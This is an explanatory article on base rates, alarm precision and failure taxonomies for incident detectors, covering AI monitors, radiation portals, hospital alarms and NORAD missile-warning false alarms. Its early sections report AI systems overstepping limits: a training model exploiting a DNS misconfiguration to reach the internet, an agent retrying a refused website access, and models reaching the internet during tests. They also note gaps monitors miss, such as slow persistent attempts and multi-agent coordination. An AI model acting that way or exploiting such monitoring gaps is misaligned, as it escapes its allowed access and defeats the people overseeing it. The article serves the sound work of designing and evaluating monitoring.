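# Base Rates and Failure Taxonomies for Detecting Incidents in AI Systems

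## What detectors count: alarms, incidents and errors

An automated detector examines a stream of events and marks a few for people to look at. Early-warning satellites do this for missile launches, radiation portals do it for trucks at a border, and AI companies now run detectors (usually called *monitors*) over the work of their own AI systems. An *incident* is an event that the detector is meant to find, such as a missile attack, a smuggled radioactive source, or an AI system entering a computer without authorisation. The detector's signal is called an *alarm*, or a *flag* in AI monitoring.

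Detectors make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is an alarm raised when there is no incident, and a *miss* is an incident that raises no alarm. A miss lets harm proceed unchecked. False alarms waste time and, in large numbers, wear people down. *False Alarm Testing for Radiation Detection Systems* (Leber and Pibida, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, warns of alarm fatigue, in which operators stop responding even to alarms that may be valid. Medical researchers have attributed patient deaths to it. Judging a detector therefore requires knowing how often incidents happen (the *base rate*), how often the detector makes each kind of error, and what causes the errors. A *failure taxonomy* classifies failures, here by cause.

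### From observation to decision

A microwave fence sensor is a simple example of these steps. A transmitter at one end of a strip of ground sends a signal to a receiver at the other end, and the received signal is the *observation*. The circuitry measures how far the signal has changed, which serves as the *score*, and raises an alarm if the change exceeds a preset *threshold*. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a manual for sites licensed by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adds two steps. The alarm has to reach security staff, who have to judge whether it is valid before anyone decides on a response. Under the manual's standard, an alarm does not count as a detection until someone has assessed it.

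AI monitors follow much the same order, with more stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and finally human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the probes as lightweight classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, even if that means some false alarms. The reviewer reads the recent reasoning and tool use of an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own. If the reviewer flags something, the investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events. Some traffic, including OpenAI's most advanced training runs, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer.

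Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes an event that OpenAI's monitoring caught in September 2026. A model in training exploited a misconfiguration in the domain name system (DNS) to reach the live internet. The monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a human responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. Most statistics would also have counted an alarm two days later as a catch, although it would have been much less useful.

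A detector with a lower threshold catches more incidents but usually raises more false alarms, a trade-off that Leber and Pibida describe as common though not universal. The trade-off is easier to manage when a quick, sensitive stage runs first, because the slower, more resource-intensive stages then examine only the events it flags. However, an event dropped at the first stage is normally not examined again.

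### The four outcomes

Each event is either an incident or harmless, and either raises an alarm or does not, which gives four outcomes. The numbers below are illustrative and cover 10,000 events, each a transcript of what an AI system read, wrote and did in one session.

| | Incident | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | 15 (caught) | 200 (false alarms) | 215 |
| **No alarm** | 5 (misses) | 9,780 (correctly passed) | 9,785 |
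| **Total** | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow from the table:

- The *base rate* is the share of all events that are incidents: 20 / 10,000, or 0.2%.
- *Recall* is the share of incidents that raise an alarm: 15 / 20, or 75%. The miss rate is the remaining 25%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless events that raise an alarm: 200 / 9,980, or 2.0%.
- *Precision* is the share of alarms that are real incidents: 15 / 215, or 7.0%.

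The phrase "false alarm rate" can be confusing because people use it both for the share of harmless events that raise an alarm and for the share of alarms that are false. For the same detector on the same day, these are 2.0% and 93%. Precision, the share of alarms that are real incidents, also depends on how rare incidents are, so it can change even if the detector does not.

To fill in the table, someone has to decide which events are incidents, and for AI agents that is often the hard part. The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash* describes how an OpenAI agent, asked to summarise public data on medical spending, was refused by the Australian Medicare website and tried another way in. Chetan Arora of Monash University told the newspaper that a monitor should treat such a second attempt as a red flag, but someone else might call it ordinary persistence. Until the operator has written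 down what the agent may do, the same transcript can be classified as an incident or as normal behaviour.

### Per transcript, per hour or per incident

An error rate means little without its unit. Leber and Pibida describe false alarm limits set per vehicle and per unit of time. A portal at a border crossing has a sensor that registers each vehicle, so false alarms can be counted per vehicle, and US standards commonly limit them to one per 1,000 vehicles. Other detectors evaluate their surroundings continuously, with no separate encounters to count, so their limit has to be per unit of time, commonly one false alarm in two hours. Converting between the two rates requires knowing the traffic. At an illustrative 3,000 vehicles a day, a portal exactly at its limit would average three false alarms a day.

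A search by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows how much the choice matters for AI. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which its models had reached the internet during tests and training. A first-stage scan for signs such as public web addresses flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then reviewed those, and the search re-identified four incidents that the company already knew about. The first stage therefore flagged 1.9% of all transcripts, or 2.3 million for each incident. A single incident can leave traces in several transcripts, because the collection included logs of subagents, which take on part of an agent's task. Four in 481 million is therefore not the share of transcripts that belong to incidents.

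Recall also depends on the unit being counted. OpenAI's reviewer examines some traffic at the end of every turn, meaning each stretch of work by the agent. If a hypothetical monitor catches 30% of harmful turns, an incident that runs over ten such turns would raise at least one alarm 97% of the time, since 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so a false positive rate of 0.1% per turn becomes an 18% chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless session of 200 turns. Both calculations treat the turns as independent, which tends to overstate the monitor's recall for incidents, because whatever disguised the agent's purpose in the first turn may well disguise it in the second.

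Some incidents exist only across many events or several agents. Arora's list of behaviour that current monitors tend to miss includes slow, persistent attempts with no dramatic moment, and coordination among agents that is visible only in the group as a whole. A monitor that judges one event at a time could judge each event correctly and still miss the incident.

### Nuisance alarms, faults and failures

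A microwave fence sensor sometimes raises an alarm in the first seconds of hard rain, when wind ripples a large puddle, or when a rabbit crosses the beam. In each case the sensor is working as designed and has detected something real. Such an alarm is called a *nuisance alarm*. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Nuisance Alarm* defines it as a response to a known stimulus, such as wind or thunder, unrelated to any intrusion attempt.

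Definitions of "false alarm" vary, which can make comparisons between published rates unreliable. Bowen and colleagues call every alarm without an intruder a "nuisance alarm" and reserve "false alarm" for those that the equipment itself generates through poor design, wrong application, neglect or a broken component. Leber and Pibida count any alarm in the absence of a source as false. Their broader definition fits the two-by-two table better because it includes both nuisance alarms and malfunctions, though the two need different fixes. Draining a puddle that sets off a sensor won't repair a bad circuit board. With AI monitors, nuisance alarms often come from tests in which a model attacks a practice target because an evaluator told it to, and the monitor correctly registers an attack. OpenAI's investigative agent can check the purpose of an evaluation, which should help identify such cases.

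In 2004, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out a standard vocabulary for malfunctions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A *fault* is the underlying defect, which can lie dormant for a long time. The input or condition that activates it is the *trigger*. The active fault puts part of the system into a wrong state, which Avižienis and colleagues call an *error*. A *failure* occurs when the wrong state reaches the output and the system no longer delivers correct service.

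Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, illustrate the chain from fault to error to failure with a programmer who writes a faulty instruction. In an invented example, the programmer of an AI monitor has it read only the first 50 pages of any transcript. That limit is the fault, and it does no harm while transcripts stay short. An agent then produces an 80-page transcript, which is the trigger. The monitor now computes its score from an incomplete text, which is an error in the technical sense. The error causes no failure if the last 30 pages are harmless, but if the agent stole a password on page 70, the monitor fails to raise an alarm, which is a miss.

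A fault can be years older than the failure that reveals it, and many faults in large software activate only under combinations of conditions that engineers struggle to reproduce. Identifying the cause also takes some judgement, since one could blame the page limit, the missing test that would have exposed it, or the deadline that left no time for testing. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell acknowledge this by defining a fault as the adjudged or hypothesised cause of an error, which lets investigators stop looking for earlier causes at some point. Two careful investigators can stop at different points, so their counts of causes will differ.

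### Rates from small counts

Detectors of rare events produce small counts, which vary a lot by chance. Suppose a warning system raised four false alarms in two years. The natural estimate is two a year, but the same system could easily have raised two or seven false alarms over the same two years.

The usual model for such counts is the Poisson distribution. If a period brings μ events on average, the chance of seeing exactly x of them is

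P(x) = e^(−μ) μ^x / x!

We can use this to calculate a 95% *confidence interval*, a range produced by a method whose ranges contain the true average at least 95% of the time. For a count of four, the lower end is 1.09, the μ at which four or more events would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 10.24, the μ at which four or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends by two years gives a range of 0.5 to 5.1 false alarms a year. Larger counts give ranges that are wider in absolute terms but narrower relative to the count. A count of 10 gives 4.8 to 18.4, from about half the count to nearly double it, while a count of 100 gives 81 to 122, about a fifth either way.

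The model assumes that events arrive independently and at a steady rate. If a loose component sets off three alarms in one afternoon, those alarms aren't independent, and counting them as three events makes the interval too narrow.

When no events occur in n trials, the true rate may still be above zero, but its 95% upper limit is about 3/n. This is called the *rule of three*. If each trial has probability p of an event, the probability of no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. The statistician Hanley published the rule in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for any n above 30, to surgeons who have yet to see a given complication.

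The rule explains some test requirements that would otherwise seem odd. To show with 95% confidence that a radiation portal raises fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 vehicles, Leber and Pibida call for 2,995 harmless passages without an alarm, or 4,742 if the test allows one. The rule also applies to misses. Bowen and colleagues recommend 30 crawl tests of each microwave sector to establish 90% detection at 95% confidence, often with an aluminium sphere on a sled in place of a crawling intruder. If the sensor detects all 30 crawls, its miss rate could still be as high as 3/30, or one in ten. Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 crawls without a miss, and the result would apply only to intruders who resemble the sphere.

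### Why misses are harder to count

The crawl test works because the tester knows when a crawl is under way, which nobody knows in ordinary operation. When an alarm sounds, someone reviews it and can record it as an incident or a false alarm, so these reviews mostly fill in the top row of the two-by-two table. For the bottom row, reviewers have only a total, 9,785 transcripts without alarms in the example, and don't know which few contain an incident.

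This hardly affects the false positive rate. If the example had 50 misses instead of 5, with the same alarms, the false positive rate would still be 2.0%, but recall would fall from 75% to 23%.

Developers tend to discover missed incidents late and by means other than their detectors. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts from its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026 and found incidents dating back to April. It explained that its usual misuse monitoring had not been running in those tests. The review missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering files for METR, an outside evaluation group. Those transcripts contained another incident, from January. At OpenAI, a retrospective search for the extent of its agents' unauthorised access was costing more than $500,000 a day, according to The Indian Express.

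Such searches are possible only if records survive. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that disabled blocking on the platforms where contractors converse with Anthropic's models to give feedback. The setting also disabled logging, so flagged traffic never reached a reviewer, and anyone who wanted to find it later had to search the raw transcripts.

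Reviewing only a sample of what the detector let through takes less work. OpenAI further reviews a random 5% of the activity that its probes let through. In the illustrative table, a 5% sample of the transcripts that raised no alarm would include none of the five missed incidents about three-quarters of the time.

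## Why rare incidents make most alarms false

Suppose a monitor examines 1,000,000 transcripts a day, and 10 of them contain an incident. The monitor catches 90% of incidents and raises an alarm on only 0.1% of harmless transcripts. On an average day, it catches 9 incidents and raises about 1,000 false alarms (0.1% of 999,990). Its precision, the share of alarms that are real incidents, is therefore 9 / 1,009, or about 0.9%.

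Most of the monitor's alarms are false even though it is working properly. Harmless transcripts outnumber incidents by about 100,000 to one, so wrongly flagging even a very small fraction of the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than true ones.

### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Bayes' theorem gives the general formula. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Incidents that raise an alarm make up a share πr of all events, and harmless events that raise an alarm make up a share (1 − π)f. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

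precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The formula is easier to use as a ratio of real alarms to false ones:

real alarms / false alarms = π/(1 − π) × r/f

The first factor is the odds of an incident before any alarm, here 1 to 99,999. The second is the strength of the alarm as evidence, here 0.9 / 0.001 = 900. Multiplying them gives about 9 real alarms to 1,000 false ones. An alarm from this monitor is strong evidence, since it raises the chance of an incident from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 112, but the chance is still low because incidents are so rare.

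To reach 50% precision, the monitor could raise only 9 false alarms a day, one for each true alarm. That requires a false positive rate of about 9 in a million, roughly 110 times lower than 0.1%. Better recall would hardly help, since catching all 10 incidents would raise precision only from 0.89% to 0.99%. The table keeps recall at 90% and varies the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
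|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Rarity also makes overall accuracy a poor measure. The monitor classifies 99.9% of transcripts correctly, but a detector that never raised an alarm would get 99.999% right. For the same reason, a company could truthfully report that 99.999% of the transcripts its monitor did not flag were harmless, even if the monitor caught no incidents.

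### Axelsson's argument about computer intrusions

People tend to leave the base rate out of such estimates, an error known as the *base-rate fallacy*. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this point to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. In *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), Erbacher returned to Axelsson's argument and urged researchers to analyse false positives as closely as true ones.

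Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and users. Its computers write about 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in about 10 records. Axelsson therefore treated every 10 records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day and a base rate of 1 in 50,000.

With a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the site gets about one false alarm a day. Precision is then 66% if the detector catches every intrusion and 58% if it catches 70% of them. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, so precision is about 2%, and Axelsson wrote that by that point nobody would care when the alarm went off.

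Axelsson then compared the 1-in-100,000 requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, including all the anomaly detectors, which flag unusual activity. Some signature detectors, which look for known attack patterns, came close to the requirement, but even their results may have overstated how well they would do in practice. In an evaluation for the US defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks while false positive rates held steady. Axelsson suspected that false positives stayed low only because the testers had not varied the harmless traffic.

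The arithmetic is correct, so whether the argument holds depends on its inputs. Axelsson acknowledged that the number of intrusions was a subjective estimate. If there were 20 intrusions a day instead of two, precision could reach 17% with 100 false alarms a day. The model also treats all intrusions as equally easy to detect.

The required false positive rate also depends on how many records count as one event. If the detector judged blocks of 1,000 records, the site would have 1,000 blocks a day, and one false alarm a day would correspond to a rate of 1 in 1,000. This rate is a hundred times higher, but it may not be easier to achieve, because each block also contains a hundred times as many records that could set off a false alarm. Axelsson recommended judging false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to detect, which avoids this problem.

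Axelsson's shakiest assumption was that a security officer would tolerate at most 50% false alarms. Nobody had tested this in intrusion detection, but research on operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. Axelsson conceded that the officer might have time to investigate every alarm, but worried that the officer would stop believing them.

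### Setting the threshold

An operator can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but will then miss more incidents. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) describes a randomised trial of hospital monitors that measure blood oxygen. Setting the alarm to sound below 85% saturation instead of the usual 90% cut alarms by 61%, but patients had significantly more episodes of genuinely low oxygen.

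A standard way to choose a threshold is to minimise expected cost. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm, and C_M the extra cost of missing an incident instead of catching it. If an event has probability p of being an incident, ignoring it costs p × C_M on average, while raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × C_F. An alarm is therefore worthwhile when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

A detector's score is usually not a probability, so the rule also needs the base rate. Let L be the *likelihood ratio* of a score, meaning how many times more often incidents produce that score than harmless events do. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of an incident after seeing the score are π/(1 − π) × L. The rule becomes

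L > (1 − π)/π × C_F/C_M

The evidence needed to justify an alarm must be about ten times stronger if incidents become ten times rarer, but only a tenth as strong if a miss becomes ten times more harmful.

The next table compares three illustrative settings of the same monitor, again with 10 incidents a day. Each false alarm costs $20, which pays for about ten minutes of a reviewer's time.

| Threshold | Recall | False alarms a day | Daily cost if a miss costs $1,000 | If a miss costs $100,000 | If a miss costs $10 million |
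|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 10 | $4,200 | $400,200 | $40.0 million |
| Middle | 90% | 1,000 | $21,000 | $120,000 | $10.0 million |
| Low | 99% | 50,000 | $1,000,100 | $1,010,000 | $2.0 million |

The high threshold is cheapest when a miss costs $1,000, the middle one at $100,000 and the low one at $10 million. In practice the base rate is uncertain, and people may disagree by orders of magnitude about the cost of a miss.

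The rule also assumes that the operator can always hire more reviewers. At ten minutes each, 50,000 false alarms would take about 1,000 people a full eight-hour day to review. A company with 20 reviewers can examine only 960 alarms a day, and that limit may determine the threshold regardless of the formula.

### Why the area under the ROC curve can mislead

A badly set threshold can make a good detector look bad, so researchers often compare detectors across all thresholds. They plot recall against the false positive rate at each threshold to get the *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen incident scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless event, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

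The AUC gives equal weight to every false positive rate from 0% to 100%, but when incidents are rare, only very low rates are workable for reviewers. A team that can handle 100 false alarms a day from 1,000,000 transcripts needs a false positive rate of at most 0.01%. That range is one ten-thousandth of the ROC plot's horizontal axis, so recall there has almost no effect on the AUC.

Two hypothetical detectors show how misleading AUC can be when incidents are rare. Detector A scores 1% of harmless transcripts above every incident and the rest below every incident. Its AUC is 0.99, but someone reading from the highest score down would go through about 10,000 harmless transcripts before reaching the first incident. Detector B ranks six of the day's ten incidents above every harmless transcript and scores the other four at random. Its AUC is only 0.80, but it catches six incidents a day with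 no false alarms.

The AUC also stays the same however rare incidents are, so you can't predict precision from it. Recall at a false positive rate low enough for reviewers to handle, such as 0.01%, is more useful. Putting the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale makes the left edge of the plot visible. Axelsson instead cut off the axis, at 5% for the weaker detectors and at 0.01% for the better ones.

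Measuring such low rates takes a lot of harmless data. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless transcripts without an alarm to show that the false positive rate is below 0.01%.

### People also miss rare targets

Whoever reviews an alarm may fail to recognise a real incident, although most of these calculations assume otherwise. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among 3 to 18 overlapping pictures of objects, a task somewhat like screening baggage. A tool was present in 50%, 10% or 1% of the images. In the 1% condition, 12 people each searched 2,000 images, about 20 of which contained a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images had one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that a long run of correct "no" answers led people to give up each search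 sooner.

In the illustrative monitor, 0.9% of alarms are real, so its reviewers would see real incidents about as rarely as the volunteers in the 1% condition saw targets. If the reviewers also missed 30%, they would recognise only about 6 of the 9 incidents that raised an alarm each day. Reading a transcript is a different task from searching a picture, so they could miss more or fewer than this.

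Some of the misses may have happened because people pressed the wrong key. In 2007, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment with 20 people and images that contained a tool 50%, 10% or 2% of the time. Ten participants could not correct their answers, and they missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools respectively. The other ten could press a key to reverse their previous answer, and they missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. In later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, however, people still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even when they could correct themselves.

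Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months, which raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

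The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation probably doesn't explain the gap, since radiologists should try harder when they believe real patients depend on them. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues found that trained screeners also miss rare targets (*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, 2013).

A particular type of target can also be rare even when targets in general are fairly common. Mitroff and Biggs studied a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs reported that detection rates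 closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency.

Rarity does not increase misses in every experiment. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes a lesion search in which it did not, even among novices, perhaps because the task was easy. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before saying one was present, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change.

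The size of that shift is uncertain. Small studies reported larger effects, which can indicate publication bias, and few studies tested prevalence below 1%. Feedback after every answer also enlarged the shift, so laboratory experiments that give such feedback may overstate the problem in workplaces where people rarely learn whether they were right.

Under the expected-cost rule, people should demand more evidence when targets are rare, provided the harm from each kind of error stays the same. Evans and colleagues consider this habit sensible in everyday life, where someone who thinks they see a flying saucer is probably mistaken. It becomes dangerous when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm and people don't settle for less evidence.

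Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to people's minds wandering from the search. One partial remedy is to mix in test images with known targets and tell people afterwards whether they answered correctly. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that this reduced misses, but the benefit for a given target depended on how often the tests featured it.

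### Alarm fatigue

Frequent false alarms may also slow people's response to real ones. Researchers have studied this most closely in hospitals. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units over 31 days. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false.

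Drew and colleagues also describe a patient's death that the press covered in 2010. Several alarms for a low heart rate had sounded before the patient's cardiac arrest, but nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

It is harder to show that false alarms themselves slow people down. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on an ordinary ward required no action. Many were nuisance alarms, since about three-quarters of those in intensive care described the patient's state correctly. Nurses responded more slowly when the same patient's monitor had raised more alarms that required no action in the previous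 two hours. The study was too small to adjust for workload, and a patient who sets off many alarms may also keep a nurse busy.

In a follow-up study, however, the number of unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours had no association with response time, according to PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017). Fewer than 1% of alarms in that study required action, and nurses took more than 10 minutes on average to respond. Responses became 15% slower with each hour of a nurse's shift. General tiredness, or habits formed over years of false alarms, may therefore matter more than a recent burst of them.

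Paine and colleagues reviewed studies published up to 2015, found only two that tested the link between alarm exposure and response time, and described the evidence for alarm fatigue as still emerging. But in a São Paulo survey, *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units* (2026), 84.8% of nurses and 69.5% of nursing technicians said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. If they are right, the cost of a false alarm includes some of the harm from real alarms that people later ignore, so a fixed $20 is too low.

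### When low precision is acceptable

Even so, a detector whose alarms are mostly false can be well worth running. If a false alarm costs $20 and a miss costs $100,000, the expected-cost rule justifies an alarm whenever the chance of an incident exceeds about 1 in 5,000. About 1 in 112 of the illustrative monitor's alarms is real. Strictly, the rule applies to the least suspicious alarm, not the average one, but the average is about 45 times the threshold. Reviewing all 1,009 alarms would cost about $20,000 a day, or $2,200 for each incident caught.

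Automated review can make much lower precision workable. In Anthropic's search of its transcripts, the first stage flagged 2.3 million transcripts for each incident that the search re-identified. Claude could read them all, which no human team could have done. Software doesn't get bored, as Axelsson feared a security officer would, but it still makes mistakes. A second detector helps less when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

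Low precision is harder to justify when an alarm leads to more than a review, because interrupting a training run or locking out a customer is far more disruptive than reading a transcript. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that for companies under attack by hackers, acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. As a compromise, it proposes rules for how long to wait before acting.

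Missile warning is an extreme case because the response could be a nuclear launch. If launching on a false alarm would be as catastrophic as failing to respond to a real attack, then C_F equals C_M, and the rule allows a launch only if an attack is more likely than not. With an illustrative base rate of 1 in 100,000, the warning data would have to be about 100,000 times more likely during a real attack than without one to meet that threshold.

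## How often the American missile warning system raised false alarms

Nobody attacked North America with missiles between 1977 and 1983, so every attack alarm that the American missile warning system raised in those years was false. There were six, 999, or nearly 19,000 false alarms, depending on how far an alarm had to escalate to be counted.

### Sensors, command posts and conferences

After two false alarms in June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked Senators Hart and Goldwater to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes a system in which satellites watched for the infrared signature of a burning rocket motor and ground radars then tracked the missile. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian command, analysed the data on computers inside Cheyenne Mountain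 in Colorado and sent the results to three other command posts: the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the nuclear bombers; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and its alternate at Fort Ritchie in Maryland. The satellites and the newer submarine-warning radars also sent data directly to all four posts, so the other three could check some of NORAD's results.

They had little time to do so. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, put the flight time of a land-based Soviet missile at 25 to 30 minutes and that of a submarine's missile at 9 to 12. When a possible launch appeared, the command posts conferred at up to three levels:

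- A *missile display conference* brought together the duty officers at the command posts. Any of the four posts could call one, and it ended when the NORAD commander judged whether there was a threat.
- A *threat assessment conference* added senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It also set off early steps to help forces survive an attack, such as preparing command aircraft for take-off.
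- A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the president. Nobody had ever convened one when Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980, and Marsh wrote in March 1985 that this was still true.

Most missile display conferences were routine. Some dealt with detections that did not look like a threatening or ambiguous launch, since many things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat as missiles do. Others took place because staff had moved or reconfigured a sensor, which could produce odd readings. A smaller number of conferences evaluated detections that might have been a threat to North America.

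### Seven years of conferences

Marsh obtained yearly figures from NORAD.

| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |
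| **Total** | **17,796** | **999** | **6** |

Hart and Goldwater give the same numbers of missile display conferences for 1979 as Marsh. Their 1980 figures run only to the end of June and show 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats, which is consistent with Marsh's totals for the full year. They also list four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, the same number as Marsh.

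On average, the command posts held about seven routine conferences a day and one on a possible threat every two and a half days. A threat assessment conference took place about once every 14 months, or 0.86 times a year. There were six of these conferences, and the 95% confidence interval for that count is 2.2 to 13.1, so the underlying rate could have been anywhere from 0.3 to 1.9 a year.

Marsh calculated a rate of one a year by dividing the six conferences by six years, although the table covers seven. This error is small compared with the width of the interval. However, Marsh then treated one a year as a known rate when estimating how often false alarms from two kinds of sensor would coincide.

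The count of six may be too low. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978), a White House memo of 21 June 1978, describes a seven-minute threat assessment conference that afternoon, which NORAD blamed on a computer mistake. Odom, an aide to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, called it the third that year, but Marsh's table has only two for all of 1978. Odom may have included a call that NORAD classified differently, or NORAD's figures may have left one out. A seventh conference would make the rate 1.0 a year, with an interval of 0.4 to 2.1.

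GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit office, is probably wrong to list a fifth threat assessment conference for 1979 and 1980, on 6 June 1980. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, says the alarm stayed below that level. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defence secretary to President Carter, and Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD briefing paper, mention only a missile display conference.

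### What counts as a false alarm

In 1984 Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey of Illinois State University simulated how false alarms might lead to accidental nuclear war. According to Marsh, they counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, an average of about 143 a year over the seven years. In their model, an alarm leads to war if it isn't resolved before the United States must launch its missiles or lose them.

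Marsh objected that NORAD did not use the term this way. Marsh counted an event as a false alarm only if the system detected a launch and wrongly labeled it a threat, and the NORAD commander called a threat assessment conference before anyone had confirmed the threat. By that definition, there were six false alarms in seven years.

| What counts as a false alarm | Number, 1977–1983 | Average per year |
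|---|---|---|
| Any missile display conference | 18,795 | 2,685 |
| A conference on a possible threat (Sennott and Crissey) | 999 | 143 |
| A threat assessment conference (Marsh) | 6 | 0.86 |
| A missile attack conference | 0 | 0 |

Sennott and Crissey's count makes sense for the question they asked, because if the danger is an alarm that lasts too long, each conference is another chance for that to happen. But the answer depends heavily on how long conferences last, and the duty officers settled most of them quickly. At most six of the 999 possible threats went on to a threat assessment conference, and none led to a missile attack conference. Treating 143 a year as the number of times the country came close to war would be a serious exaggeration.

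It is also unclear when an alarm counts as resolved. On 3 June 1980, staff at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the missiles on their displays were not real, but the threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time a real land-based missile would have landed. The alarm would therefore count as a near disaster in a model that defines resolution as the end of the conference, but not in one that defines it as the point when staff reached their conclusion.

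Marsh's definition is closer to what most people would mean by a serious false alarm, but it depends on how people responded as well as on what the detector did. The table lists six events from early 1980 that show how much this matters. Its details come from the Department of Defense, Hart and Goldwater, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980), and Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980).

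| Date in 1980 | What the system showed | Highest conference | Military response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 March | A simulated target, taken for a real one | Missile display | None |
| 6 March | Test data, sent out as real | Missile display | None |
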